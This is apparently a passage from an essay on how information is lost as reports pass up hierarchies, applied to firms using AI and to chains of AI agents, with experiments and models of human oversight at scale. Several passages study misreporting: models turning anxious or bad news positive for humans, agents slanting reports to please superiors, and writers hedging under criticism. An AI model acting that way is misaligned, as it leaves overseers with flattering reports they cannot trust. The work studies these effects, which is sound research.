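This challenges the idea that whatever doesn't reach the top is lost. In Williamson's model the head has to give up depth for breadth, but in Garicano's the head doesn't need the depth. So finding that executives hear about 1 percent of what happens below them would not show that they had lost control. That depends on how many of the problems that need their decision reach them, which is much harder to measure.

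But some of the information that stays below is still lost. A worker refers a problem only if he realizes he can't solve it, so he won't refer one he wrongly believes he has solved. And if twenty foremen each fix one cracked casting, none has a problem left to refer, though together the cracks might show that a supplier's sand is bad.

The language people use to report exceptions can also make the reports less exact. Garicano and Prat present a model in which a salesman uses a limited vocabulary to describe customers' problems to an engineer. The most efficient vocabulary has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones. If a firm used such a vocabulary to refer problems up the hierarchy, the rare problems, which travel furthest, would have the vaguest descriptions.

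Garicano's approach also explains the span of control. If each worker refers one problem a day and an expert needs half an hour for each, the expert can support 16 workers in an eight-hour day. Halving either the time per problem or the number of problems each worker refers doubles that to 32.

### What share of the reports can the top read?

Some organizations can't rely on their workers to know what to refer upward. If the head wants to judge for herself, the volume of reports limits how much she can check. Coverage is the share of reports produced at the bottom that the top can read.

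Suppose the bottom produces V reports a day and the head can read C of them. Summaries stay the same length at every level, and each has room for the details of only one report. If managers pass on a share k₁ of what they receive at the first link, k₂ at the second, and so on over m links, the head receives V × k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ reports. She can read only C, so at best

Coverage = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ = C/V

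The number of layers has no effect on the share of reports that reaches the head. If the bottom produces 10,000 reports and the head reads 100, coverage is 1 percent, whether managers pass on about 32 percent at each of four equally selective links or 10 percent at each of two. Tullock's argument about talent is a special case, in which a head who could absorb only one person's findings received one part in 625.

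Flattening the hierarchy still reduces the noise that managers add in relaying reports. With 10,000 workers who each write one report a day, and a fidelity of 0.90:

| Span | Links | Reports the head reads | Equivalent in accurate reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 100 | 66 | 0.66% |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 81 | 0.81% |
| 10 | 4 | 200 | 131 | 1.31% |

Removing two links helps much less than doubling the number of reports the head reads. While she reads 100 reports, the share could not exceed 1 percent even if every link relayed reports perfectly. If each worker began to write ten reports a day, the limit would fall to 0.1 percent.

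How much low coverage matters depends on what she wants to know. Low coverage does no harm when reports can be added up, like sales figures, and she can learn about common problems from a sample. A fault that appears in 1 percent of reports has a 63 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 100, whether the firm produces ten thousand reports or ten million. But a warning that appears in only one report has a 1 percent chance of being in her sample in the smaller firm and a 0.001 percent chance in the larger one. If her sample misses it, she depends on the people below her to recognize its importance.

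An overloaded head also loses control over decisions that are formally hers. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, dropped the assumption that everyone has the same aims. In their model, a superior who hasn't had time to study the options approves her subordinate's proposal, because she might choose something worse on her own. He then has what they call real authority, although she can still overrule him. This also helps her, because he works harder on proposals that are likely to stand. Aghion and Tirole even argue that, in a sense, the best organizations always overload their superiors.

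### Firms that use AI

AI could let a manager supervise more people by taking over routine coordination. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks what happens if some decisions still need a person, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. In his model, each subordinate takes up a share c of a manager's time, where

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI the firm has, γ measures how effectively AI cuts routine work, and f is the share that AI can't remove. The manager can supervise at most 1/c people. As K grows, this number approaches 1/f.

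Suppose a manager with a 40-hour week spends four hours on each subordinate, including three hours on routine matters. She can supervise 10 people. If AI eliminated the routine work entirely, she could supervise at most 40. A firm with 10,000 workers would then need three links instead of four. If AI could also take over the remaining hour, her span would have no limit and one link would be enough.

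The result therefore depends on f, which Farach assumes and does not measure. He cites a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues that tested AI models on choices between ways of continuing a piece of work. The models chose correctly 62.3 percent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0 percent when it would emerge only after substantial further work. This makes a positive f plausible for now, but training improved the models' performance, so f may not stay positive. Farach suggests checking whether managers still spend the same time reviewing each subordinate's important decisions after AI has taken over the routine work.

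Xu and colleagues add AI that makes convincing mistakes to Garicano's model, so that people have to check its answers. They find that the span of control, the number of workers per expert, first narrows and widens only later as AI improves. Suppose 160 workers refer 160 hard problems a day to 10 experts, a span of 16. AI takes over enough easy work to replace half the workers, but the hard problems remain, so the other 80 workers still need 10 experts and the span falls to 8. The firm then fills those 80 jobs with more knowledgeable workers, who can check the AI and solve more of the hard problems themselves. Once they refer only 32 a day, two experts are enough, and the span rises to 40. A firm that dismissed its experts at the start would have nobody to handle the referrals.

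The kind of workers a firm needs also depends on how it uses AI. Xu and colleagues expect a firm to hire fewer but more skilled beginners if AI replaces part of the workers' job. The firm can hire less skilled beginners if AI helps workers do more themselves, or if it assists or partly replaces the experts.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, predict flatter hierarchies and wider spans of control, with middle managers particularly exposed under some conditions. They assume that the cost of AI rises no faster with capability than the cost of people rises with skill. Even if that holds, a firm may keep people in some roles because AI mistakes would be riskier there.

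Some evidence already links AI to flatter firms. Farach reports that Ewens and Giroud (2025) studied more than 3,100 firms and found that US public companies reduced their management layers after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues (2023) found that firms investing in AI moved toward flatter structures, with proportionally fewer middle and senior employees. Farach warns that neither result shows whether human decisions are limiting spans of control.

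Firms may also be removing layers for reasons other than AI. Patacconi cites a 2006 study by Rajan and Wulf, which found that American corporations had been removing layers for about 20 years. He also cites later work that linked flatter firms to foreign competition. A firm that adopts AI may already have been reorganizing.

Xu and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that early-career employment fell by about 13 percent after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. Having fewer juniors per senior employee suggests narrower spans of control, as Xu and colleagues predict for the early stages, whereas having fewer management layers suggests wider ones. Both changes could be happening at once, in different firms or at different levels of the same firm.

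Fewer layers also don't guarantee that the head is better informed. At a fidelity of 0.90, removing one link raises the accuracy of what she reads by 11 percent. But if AI helps her staff write 12 percent more reports and she reads no more than before, she has accurate knowledge of a slightly smaller share of the reports.

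## Experiments with AI systems that report to one another, 2025–2026

Researchers can easily follow the same report through many levels of AI systems, which is hard to do in a firm. They can pass one text along a chain of a hundred language models, repeat this a hundred times, and count what is missing after each model. The results support several of the older claims about what gets lost, but not the assumption that every level loses the same share of the information that reaches it.

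### A hundred relays of one article

For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. It contained 26 checkable facts, including the cost of $4.7 million, the 6–3 council vote, and a councilman's argument that the budget was likely to increase. They gave it to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model, which hadn't seen the article, received that message and the same instruction. After 100 relays, a last copy rewrote the text for a human reader. They ran the chain 100 times.

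On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts (34 percent) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays, after which about nine facts were left. Rewriting the text for a human reader restored almost none of the lost facts.

No constant fidelity fits both parts of this result:

| Relays | Facts left in the experiment | At a fidelity of 0.948 | At a fidelity of 0.989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
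| 20 | About 9 | 8.9 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 0.1 | 8.6 |

The geometric model does not fit this experiment, at least when it uses a single fidelity for the whole message. A fidelity that matches the first 20 relays predicts that almost nothing would remain after 100, while one that matches the end of the chain predicts more than twice as many facts after 20 relays as actually remained.

One reason is that some kinds of facts disappear much faster than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara estimated half-lives, meaning the number of relays after which half of the facts of a given kind are gone. Each half-life corresponds to a fidelity:

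| Kind of fact | Half-life in relays | Equivalent fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges and claims | 1 | 0.50 |
| Quotes, percentages and durations | 1 to 3 | 0.50 to 0.79 |
| Votes, dates and people's names | 7 to 57 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Places, organizations, sums of money and quantities | Over 100 | Above 0.993 |

The most fragile facts are lost first, so the average fidelity of those that remain rises. This is a problem for a model with a single α, which assumes that the same fraction is retained at every level. Ouchi's two kinds of control pose the same problem.

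The other reason is that the text shrank to about 50 words. A model that has to pick out the important parts of 195 words will cut something, but it can pass on nearly all of a text already reduced to its essentials. Between the 20th relay and the 100th, fidelity was above 0.999. The early cuts were a result of the instruction, so a model told to preserve every detail would presumably have lost less.

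This levelling off does little to help a large organization, because a hierarchy with six links lies entirely in the steep part of the curve. If each link has an even chance of dropping a hedge, the hedge has a 1 in 64 chance of getting through all six.

Bartlett's participants lost names and numbers first, whereas these chains never lost the name of the city. But like the people in Graeber and colleagues' experiments, the models dropped the information that shows how far to trust a claim. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this separately with ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, which made the same claims but ranged in tone from extremely cautious to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays they were all close to 4.4, so a reader could hardly tell a guess from a firm finding.

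The models also selected among arguments. When one text contained four arguments about a housing plan or a controversial speaker, the two that people usually find persuasive kept 25 percent of their content on average and the other two kept 14 percent. This gap mostly disappeared when each argument was passed on in a separate text. The environmental case for new housing, for example, kept 34 percent of its content on its own but only 14 percent alongside the other three arguments. The usual defence of a hierarchy assumes this kind of selection, but the head may most need to hear an argument that few people would think of themselves.

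### What readers made of the result

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each type of text and showed them either the original or the final version. Those who read the original news article answered 81 percent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for those who read the relayed version. Hardly anyone who read the relayed version could say how many jobs the project would create or which councilman had opposed it. But these readers noticed that something was missing and rated the article less informative.

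Readers of the sweetener texts had no such warning. They rated the relayed versions as more credible than the originals, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale for a cautious text and 0.90 for an assertive one. They also found the relayed versions' degree of confidence more appropriate. Relaying a report many times may therefore make a superior trust it more, even though it removes the signs he would need to judge how much to trust it.

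Tullock and Downs expected bad news to soften on its way up because officials want to please their superiors. In another of these tests, bad news softened although no one's career was at stake. Ghafouri and Ferrara had a model relay a social media post by someone anxious about starting a new job. After 100 relays, 96 percent of the chains still produced an anxious post. When the model rewrote these posts for a human reader, only 27 percent remained anxious, and 55 percent became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that models learn in training to treat "helpful" as "positive". If they are right, overly positive reports at the top could come mainly from the last step, where a model writes for a human, and shortening the chain below that step would not help. The evidence is limited to one post and one model.

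### When errors replace facts

Earlier chains also levelled off, but much lower. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small language models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. In their hardest setting, each round took the text through French, Thai, Chinese and German, in varying order, with two models sharing the work. After 10 rounds, 5.4 percent of the statements still agreed with the original, and after 100 rounds 4 percent did. If every round had preserved the same fraction of what it received, at the rate fitted to the first 10 rounds, less than one part in a trillion would have remained after 100.

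The library article lost facts mostly by omission, so what remained was usually true, but translation replaced correct facts with wrong ones. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds of translation through Thai, the story had become one in which a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock, and something exploded. The head of an organization who received this version would see no gaps to ask about.

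News items lost accuracy faster in some languages than in others. With one of the models, they lost it about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less Thai in training. French chains that mixed two models did worse than chains of either model alone, while mixed Thai chains performed between the two models.

Much of this loss was noise of the kind von Neumann studied. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy slipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, presumably because the model had reached a wording that came back unchanged from each further round of translation. A stricter instruction not to add, omit or change anything also helped. People have no such setting,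 so in this respect an AI chain can be much more reliable than a human one.

When Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase news items in English instead of translating them, accuracy was still falling at the end of the 100-link chain.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that simulate social behavior with language models, gives a reason not to treat such chains as evidence about people. Models in a typical telephone experiment rephrase a text without memory or beliefs of their own, whereas people absorb a story and retell it later. The audit repeated five well-known experiments under stricter rules and found that effects such as the decay of messages could disappear or even reverse. This objection is weaker for questions about AI systems, because many of them receive only a text and an instruction.

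### Notes for a successor

The library article contained everything worth knowing from the start. A report on unfinished work is harder to write because its author may not yet know which details matter. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) used 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules to measure what such reports lose.

In one world, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts an operation, and everything stops three moves later unless the player has completed it correctly. The player has to discover all this by trial and error. The rules of each world fit in 300 characters. Models that received them from the designer scored at least 4.6 out of 5 on average, while models that received nothing scored between 1.1 and 2.2.

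Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The starting position changed every round, so a note was useful only if it stated a general rule. The average scores in the last four rounds were:

| Model | One agent with memory | Chain of notes | Loss | Loss as a share of what the single agent learned |
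|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.57 | 4.12 | 0.44 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 3.77 | 0.64 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.07 | 2.40 | 0.67 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.59 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.13 | 1.87 | 0.26 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.22 | 1.79 | 0.43 | 39% |

After eight rounds, most of the chains had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four.

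To find the cause, Liu added two more kinds of chain. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier rounds instead of a note. In the other, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could read the complete record first. Comparing these chains splits the loss into three parts. For the ten worlds where each model had lost the most, the results in points were:

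| Model | Total loss | From summarizing earlier summaries | From summarizing once | From changing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Replacing the agent did little or no harm, since a newcomer with the full record did about as well as an agent that had been there throughout. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Writing each note from the full record instead, with the same 300-character limit, recovered 70 percent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It recovered only 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because that model was also worse at summarizing a full record.

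Liu chose these worlds after seeing where the loss was largest, so chance probably exaggerated both the loss and the recovery. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost, or 61 percent.

Writing from the record is a form of Downs's bypass. In a firm, someone has to spend time reading the whole file. An AI system can read it much faster, though the file eventually becomes too long for it as well.

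The notes also throw light on the dispute about whether later links can repair earlier damage. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule that one note stated correctly was still correct in the next note 89 percent of the time, close to the fidelity of 0.90 in many of the examples above. If nothing replaced lost rules, only 44 percent would survive seven handoffs. But a missing rule turned up in the next note 14 percent of the time, because each agent also learned something from its own round. Losing 11 percent of the known rules and finding 14 percent of the missing ones at each step would lead to a steady state in which notes contain

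0.14/(0.14 + 0.11) = 0.56

of the rules. The real notes rose from 30 percent to 50 percent by the fifth round and stayed there. Marris and Mueller were therefore right that later links can restore what earlier ones lost, provided that the people there have a source of their own. Mistakes were about as hard to repair as gaps. When a note stated a rule wrongly, the next note corrected it only 16 percent of the time and repeated the error 60 percent of the time.

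The loss was larger in worlds that were harder to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds that the single agent solved within two rounds, 0.62 points in those the single agent solved in the third or fourth round, and 1.01 points in the rest. Some rules become visible only by comparing several rounds. An agent that has seen one round doesn't know which of its observations will matter, so it leaves important ones out of its report, and no one can compare them later.

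Instructing writers to revise the earlier note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little. The reminder in Graeber and colleagues' experiments worked because people already knew the information and had only failed to mention it. Allowing notes of 1,500 characters instead of 300 did help. GPT-6.1 Sol's score in the ten worlds rose from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for observations that nobody could explain yet.

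### Sending conclusions instead of facts

A report can be useless even when its author is honest and understands everything in it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of an order for one of two equally likely types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. If each reports the probability that the two match, both correctly say 50 percent, whichever type they have seen. If each instead reports the type, the two reports together show whether the delivery matches the order.

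They define the loss from such reports as

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P)

where Y is the right answer, U is everything the agents know privately, S is what they all know, and P is the set of probabilities they report. It measures how much the private facts would still reveal about the answer to someone who had already read the reports. In the connector example, the loss is one full bit, the entire answer.

In a larger test with connector types, capacities and temperatures, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. But in a task with three sensors whose errors were independent, the probabilities were enough to reconstruct exactly what someone with all the readings would believe. A manager can therefore safely send up only a conclusion when the pieces of evidence are independent, but whoever combines the reports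 needs the underlying facts when those facts matter only in combination.

It also helps if the superior asks first. In another task, one agent held a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and the other needed one of them. The first agent could send only 64 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When it didn't know the question and filled the message by a fixed rule, the other agent got the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent asked first, it got all 100 right. The advantage disappeared once a compact code let the whole manual fit into the message. With a manual of 1,024 entries, however, a model that received the whole table found the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases, and needed more time to reason to get all 25. These exchanges involved only one step, so they don't show how losses add up over several.

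*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between sharing facts and sharing opinions. It compared each group with independent copies of the same model, using the same total number of tokens. When all members had the same information, existing methods such as debate did no better than a majority vote among the copies. When each member held different facts and forwarded them, the accuracy of the larger model's groups exceeded by about a third the chance that at least one independent copy was right. Reasoning separately and voting doesn't give the other members a fact that only one of them holds.

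The researchers also limited each agent to reading one message but let it give that right to another agent. Identical agents then formed hubs, in which one member collected enough reading rights to see everything, and accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. When a cap prevented any member from collecting that many rights, the agents formed relays. As in Bolton and Dewatripont's theory, the limit on how much each member could read shaped who reported to whom.

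### Managers who send work back

Besides passing on reports, an AI manager usually divides the work and judges the results, and it may demand changes. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested the power to demand changes on its own. Teams of five AI agents used specifications and customer reviews to write business reports about 43 laptops. For each laptop, one team had a manager who could reject work and order a revision, and an otherwise identical team had a manager who could only comment.

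A panel of five AI judges rated the reports from teams without this authority slightly higher for usefulness, at 4.72 out of 5 compared with 4.62, and found them a little clearer. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports preferred the version from the team without it in 21 of 39 choices, which is too close to an even split to confirm the judges' view. Giving managers the authority raised token use by 51.5 percent.

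The drafts give better evidence of what revision did. First drafts from both kinds of team contained about the same number of hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Second drafts added nearly two hedges per 1,000 words but typically kept 88 percent of the first draft's text. Final reports from teams under a manager with authority had 53 percent more hedges than those from the other teams. The writers apparently responded to criticism by hedging their claims without reconsidering the analysis. They yielded to the manager even though, unlike the superiors in Tullock's model, it could neither reward nor punish them.

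Hedges became more common here, whereas they disappeared in Ghafouri and Ferrara's article, and the wording did not follow the evidence in either case. The tasks explain at least part of the difference, since picking out the important parts favors bare facts and answering a critic favors caution.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, reached a much more favorable verdict on hierarchy. They divided a team into a layer that plans, a layer that drafts and reviews an answer, and a layer that finalizes it, and compared this with a flat team in which the same agents discussed everything as peers. Scores out of 100, flat team first, were:

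| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (combining facts from several texts) | 50 → 69 | 48 → 58 | 15 → 33 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading questions, some unanswerable) | 29 → 63 | 31 → 63 | 28 → 45 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 62 → 65 | 69 → 60 | 37 → 34 |

The layered teams also used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens.

The studies' findings on cost conflict largely because their flat teams are organized differently. In Agachan and colleagues' flat team, work passes once from the researcher to the analyst, then to the writer and then to the critic. Giving the manager authority adds rework to this sequence. In Wang and colleagues' flat team, seven agents share one long conversation, and with added layers most of them no longer have to read most of it. Their planners can also decide that a question needs only one drafter, so some of the saving may come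 from using fewer agents.

To explain the conflicting results on quality, Agachan and colleagues suggest that a manager helps when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only offer an opinion. Their experiment tests only the claim about harm. Almost every laptop report in both kinds of team stated the specifications correctly, so the managers had nothing to fix. The results on MuSR fit the explanation if we distinguish questions that have a right answer from questions whose answer a manager can easily check. A manager can look up whether a passage contains a date, but to check who committed the murder in a long story, it has to solve the mystery again.

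Hierarchy did well in a third setting, where the results of the work are easy to see. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, had teams of up to 50 simulated firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters fight wildfires in 25 missions. Some managers divided up work that could be done at the same time, such as searching different areas. Others scheduled work in phases, so that helicopters carried firefighters to a fire only after drones had found it. Managers could supervise other managers. Hierarchies that people designed for each mission scored 64 percent higher on average than four earlier systems, and those that a language model designed scored 44 percent higher.

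These managers resemble Radner's more than Tullock's, because they take over work that would otherwise overload a single planner. But the earlier systems differed from the new one in many ways, so the extra layers may not account for all of the improvement. Ji and colleagues scored the missions but did not measure how much information each layer lost.

### What another layer costs

Rong He estimated that loss from existing records of AI agents at work. Suppose an agent that receives b findings keeps each one with probability 0.571 × b⁻⁰·³⁴, so that it overlooks a larger share when it has more to read. If N findings pass through k links, and every agent in between handles the same number of items, each agent receives N¹ᐟᵏ of them. Multiplying the probabilities for all k links gives each finding a 0.571ᵏ × N⁻⁰·³⁴ chance of reaching the top. The factor N⁻⁰·³⁴, which reflects the amount of reading,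 is the same for every k. Adding layers therefore doesn't reduce the loss from having too much to read, and each added layer multiplies a finding's chance of reaching the top by another 0.571.

Orders on the way down cause a further loss. From 1,012 records in which annotators had marked failures of coordination, He estimated that an agent understands a brief from another agent 93.9 percent of the time. This is the nearest thing in these studies to Williamson's α, although it rests mostly on one system whose number of handoffs varied enough to measure the effect. Since a flat arrangement needs no such brief, the number of findings that reach the top is

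Y = 0.571ᵏ × 0.939ᵏ⁻¹ × N⁰·⁶⁶

About 55 of every 1,000 findings reach the top through one link, 29 through two and 16 through three. Each additional link reduces the number that arrive by 46 percent.

That figure is probably too high. He measured the 0.571 by checking whether an agent whose search returned a single result mentioned that result in its next step. An agent that rightly ignored a useless result therefore counts as having lost it. The measurement also involved no second agent. Liu's agents, which had reason to retain information, preserved 89 percent of correct rules at each handoff.

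He nevertheless finds a case for layers, because they leave the head with fewer items to absorb. If 2 percent of those items are wrong and a single wrong one spoils the result, the best number of links is two for 100 findings, three for 10,000 and four for a million. But this assumes that a summary of many findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding, which would require summarizing to remove mistakes made lower down. Liu's agents usually copied them. The argument from cost is stronger. Agents become expensive when they have long records to reread, and He calculates that two links deliver more than one for the same money once a task involves more than about 400 findings.

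Research on which team structure works best has not produced a reliable rule either. According to He, one study that planted faulty agents in teams found that teams with hierarchical oversight coped better than those that relied on discussion among equals. He also describes *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, in which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 180 configurations of five team structures. Their model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance across six benchmarks.

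None of these experiments follows a report up through a large hierarchy. The long chains have up to 100 links, but each agent hears from only one other. In a reporting tree, a manager has to merge several reports, so the loss might not level off as it did in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. Their messages stabilized at about 50 words, which the next agent could pass on nearly whole. A manager with ten subordinates would receive ten such messages, or about 500 words. If he could send up only 50, he would have to cut nine tenths, and so would his superior. The loss would then continue at every link, much as in Tullock's argument about talent.

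The experiments with managers, by contrast, have few layers. Agachan and colleagues' teams have a single manager above four workers, and Wang and colleagues' three layers are stages that a task passes through once, with only two links between them. Deeper hierarchies are also rare in ordinary use. Among 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex that He examined, 563 agents, or 7.8 percent, delegated work to another agent, and none of those helpers delegated any of it further.

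## What the models predict as AI layers and report volume grow

The experiments so far are too shallow or too narrow to show how a large organization of AI agents would behave, but we can use the models to predict it. Suppose two people run a firm whose workers and managers are all AI agents. The managers pass the workers' reports up and orders down, and the number of workers grows from a thousand to a million.

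### The numbers in the example

The two people act as a single head, with ten AI managers directly below them, and each AI manager has ten agents directly below it. If there are a thousand agents at the bottom, they are three links from the people. If there are a million, they are six links away, with 111,110 AI managers in the five layers between the people and the bottom.

Each agent writes one 200-word report a day. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that rate, one person reading for seven hours a day could read about 100,000 words, or 500 reports. The two people could therefore read about 1,000 reports a day if they did nothing else.

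| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Span, s | 10 | Assumed |
| Fidelity per link | 0.90 | Assumed, but close to the 0.89 that Liu measured for rules in short notes |
| Compliance parameter, α | 0.94 | Rong He's estimate of how often an agent understands another's brief |
| Reading speed | 238 words a minute | Measured in people |
| Reports | One of 200 words per agent per day | Assumed |
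| Reading capacity, C | 1,000 reports a day | Calculated from the two rows above |

The value of α is a stand-in, since an agent can understand a brief and still not carry it out. Other writers assume a value. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, applies the same multiplication to chains of AI agents, with each agent losing 3 percent of the intent that reaches it, so that five agents lose 14.1 percent of the original intent and ten lose 26.3 percent.

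A span of 10 would be ordinary for a human manager. Fortune (2026) describes bosses who now have 12 subordinates rather than six. These human spans are weak evidence of how many agents an AI manager can direct.

### Two rates of decline

With a span of s, N agents are logₛ N links from the top. If each link has fidelity f, the share of a report that arrives intact is

Accuracy = f^(logₛ N) = N^(ln f / ln s)

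For a fidelity of 0.90 and a span of 10, the exponent is −0.105/2.303, or about −0.046. If each of N agents writes one report and the people can read C reports, coverage, the share of reports they can read, is C/N, so its exponent is −1.

| Agents | Links | Accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.73 | 100% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.66 | 10% | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.59 | 1% | 0.59% |
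| 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.1% | 0.053% |

Each time the organization grows tenfold, the people lose a tenth of their accuracy and nine tenths of their coverage. Relay errors alone would destroy nine tenths of a report only after 22 links, which at this span would require 10²² agents. The volume of reports should therefore become a serious problem long before relay errors do.

This order doesn't depend much on the assumed fidelity. Accuracy falls more slowly than coverage whenever fidelity is greater than 1/s, or 0.10 in this example. But low fidelity could make relay errors the bigger problem in a small firm. By Rong He's estimates, an agent that receives ten findings passes on each with a probability of 0.26. Less than 2 percent of findings would then survive three links, so a head with time to read everything from a thousand agents would still learn very little. His estimates probably exaggerate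 the loss, and they include findings that agents overlooked because they had too much to read, so they combine relay errors with the effect of limited reading time.

Wider spans and better models mostly improve accuracy:

| Change to the example | Accuracy exponent | Accuracy at 1,000 agents | Accuracy at a million | Coverage at a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.046 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.1% |
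| Span of 100 | −0.023 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.1% |
| Fidelity of 0.99 | −0.004 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.1% |
| Reports of 20 words | −0.046 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1% |
| Ten reports per agent | −0.046 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.01% |

Shorter reports raise coverage only by leaving things out. Better models could also lower coverage, because an agent that does more work has more to report. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second, while people read about 5.3. At these rates, a person reading nonstop would fall behind a single agent writing nonstop.

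The firm could hire more readers, but it would need 2,000 people to keep coverage at 100 percent for a million agents. Those people would also have to report to someone, and with a span of 10, their own hierarchy would have four links.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

To illustrate Tullock's claim about complex messages, suppose each part of a plan has a 99 percent chance of surviving each link. A plan with ten parts arrives intact 74 percent of the time over three links and 55 percent over six. For a plan with a hundred parts, the figures are 5 percent and 0.2 percent. A firm of a million agents should therefore still manage simple campaigns but almost never carry out an elaborate one exactly as intended.

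Researchers could test this by sending long and short plans down the same hierarchy. If the long plans arrived intact nearly as often as the short ones, Tullock would be wrong about AI agents. That could happen if every manager could look up the original plan.

Better models may not eliminate the loss. In Liu's experiments, weaker models lost most in worlds that the strongest ones found easy, and using a stronger model only shifted the loss to harder problems. A firm that buys stronger models will probably give them harder problems.

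Downs would expect AI managers to slant their reports toward what their superiors want. If each manager's report makes results look 2 percent better than the report it is based on, results look 6 percent better after three layers and 13 percent better after six. AI managers have no careers to protect, but training may have given them a similar habit. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent's tendency to flatter and obey may make it reluctant to challenge a request.

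A fair test would be to give the same facts to two identical hierarchies, telling the managers in one that the people hope to continue a project and the managers in the other that the people hope to cancel it. If both hierarchies sent up equally favorable reports, Downs's explanation would fail for these agents. If the reports were too favorable in both, that would instead suggest the agents generally treat "helpful" as "positive", as Ghafouri and Ferrara suspected.

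Williamson's model predicts a limit on firm size, but where that limit falls is very uncertain. An AI manager that is a copy of the workers costs as much to run as they do, so β in his formula is 1. If running an agent costs half of what a fully controlled agent's output is worth, the most profitable firm has 100,000 agents at an α of 0.90 and a billion at 0.94. If agents cost much less than that, the formula sets no practical limit.

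Misdirected work may do harm, but the formula treats it only as wasted. Suppose agents cost nothing to run, α is 0.94, and a misdirected action does three times as much harm as a well-directed one does good. The firm then does more good than harm only if more than 75 percent of its actions follow the people's wishes. Over four links 78 percent do, but over five only 73 percent do, so the firm should stop at 10,000 agents. The best size rises to a million agents if the harm is twice the benefit, and to 100 billion if the two are equal.

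Restricting what agents can do could therefore matter as much as making them understand orders better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that no agent pass on more authority than it received. This rule would leave α unchanged but limit the damage a misunderstanding can do.

Williamson assumes that losses multiply, so if each of six links keeps 94 percent of the people's intentions, about 69 percent should reach the bottom. The assumption would be wrong if each link, measured separately, kept 94 percent but well over 69 percent reached the bottom. For that to happen, agents would have to question orders that make no sense. Tomašev and colleagues fear that each agent in a long chain will instead act as "an unthinking router" and pass on any request that doesn't break an explicit rule.

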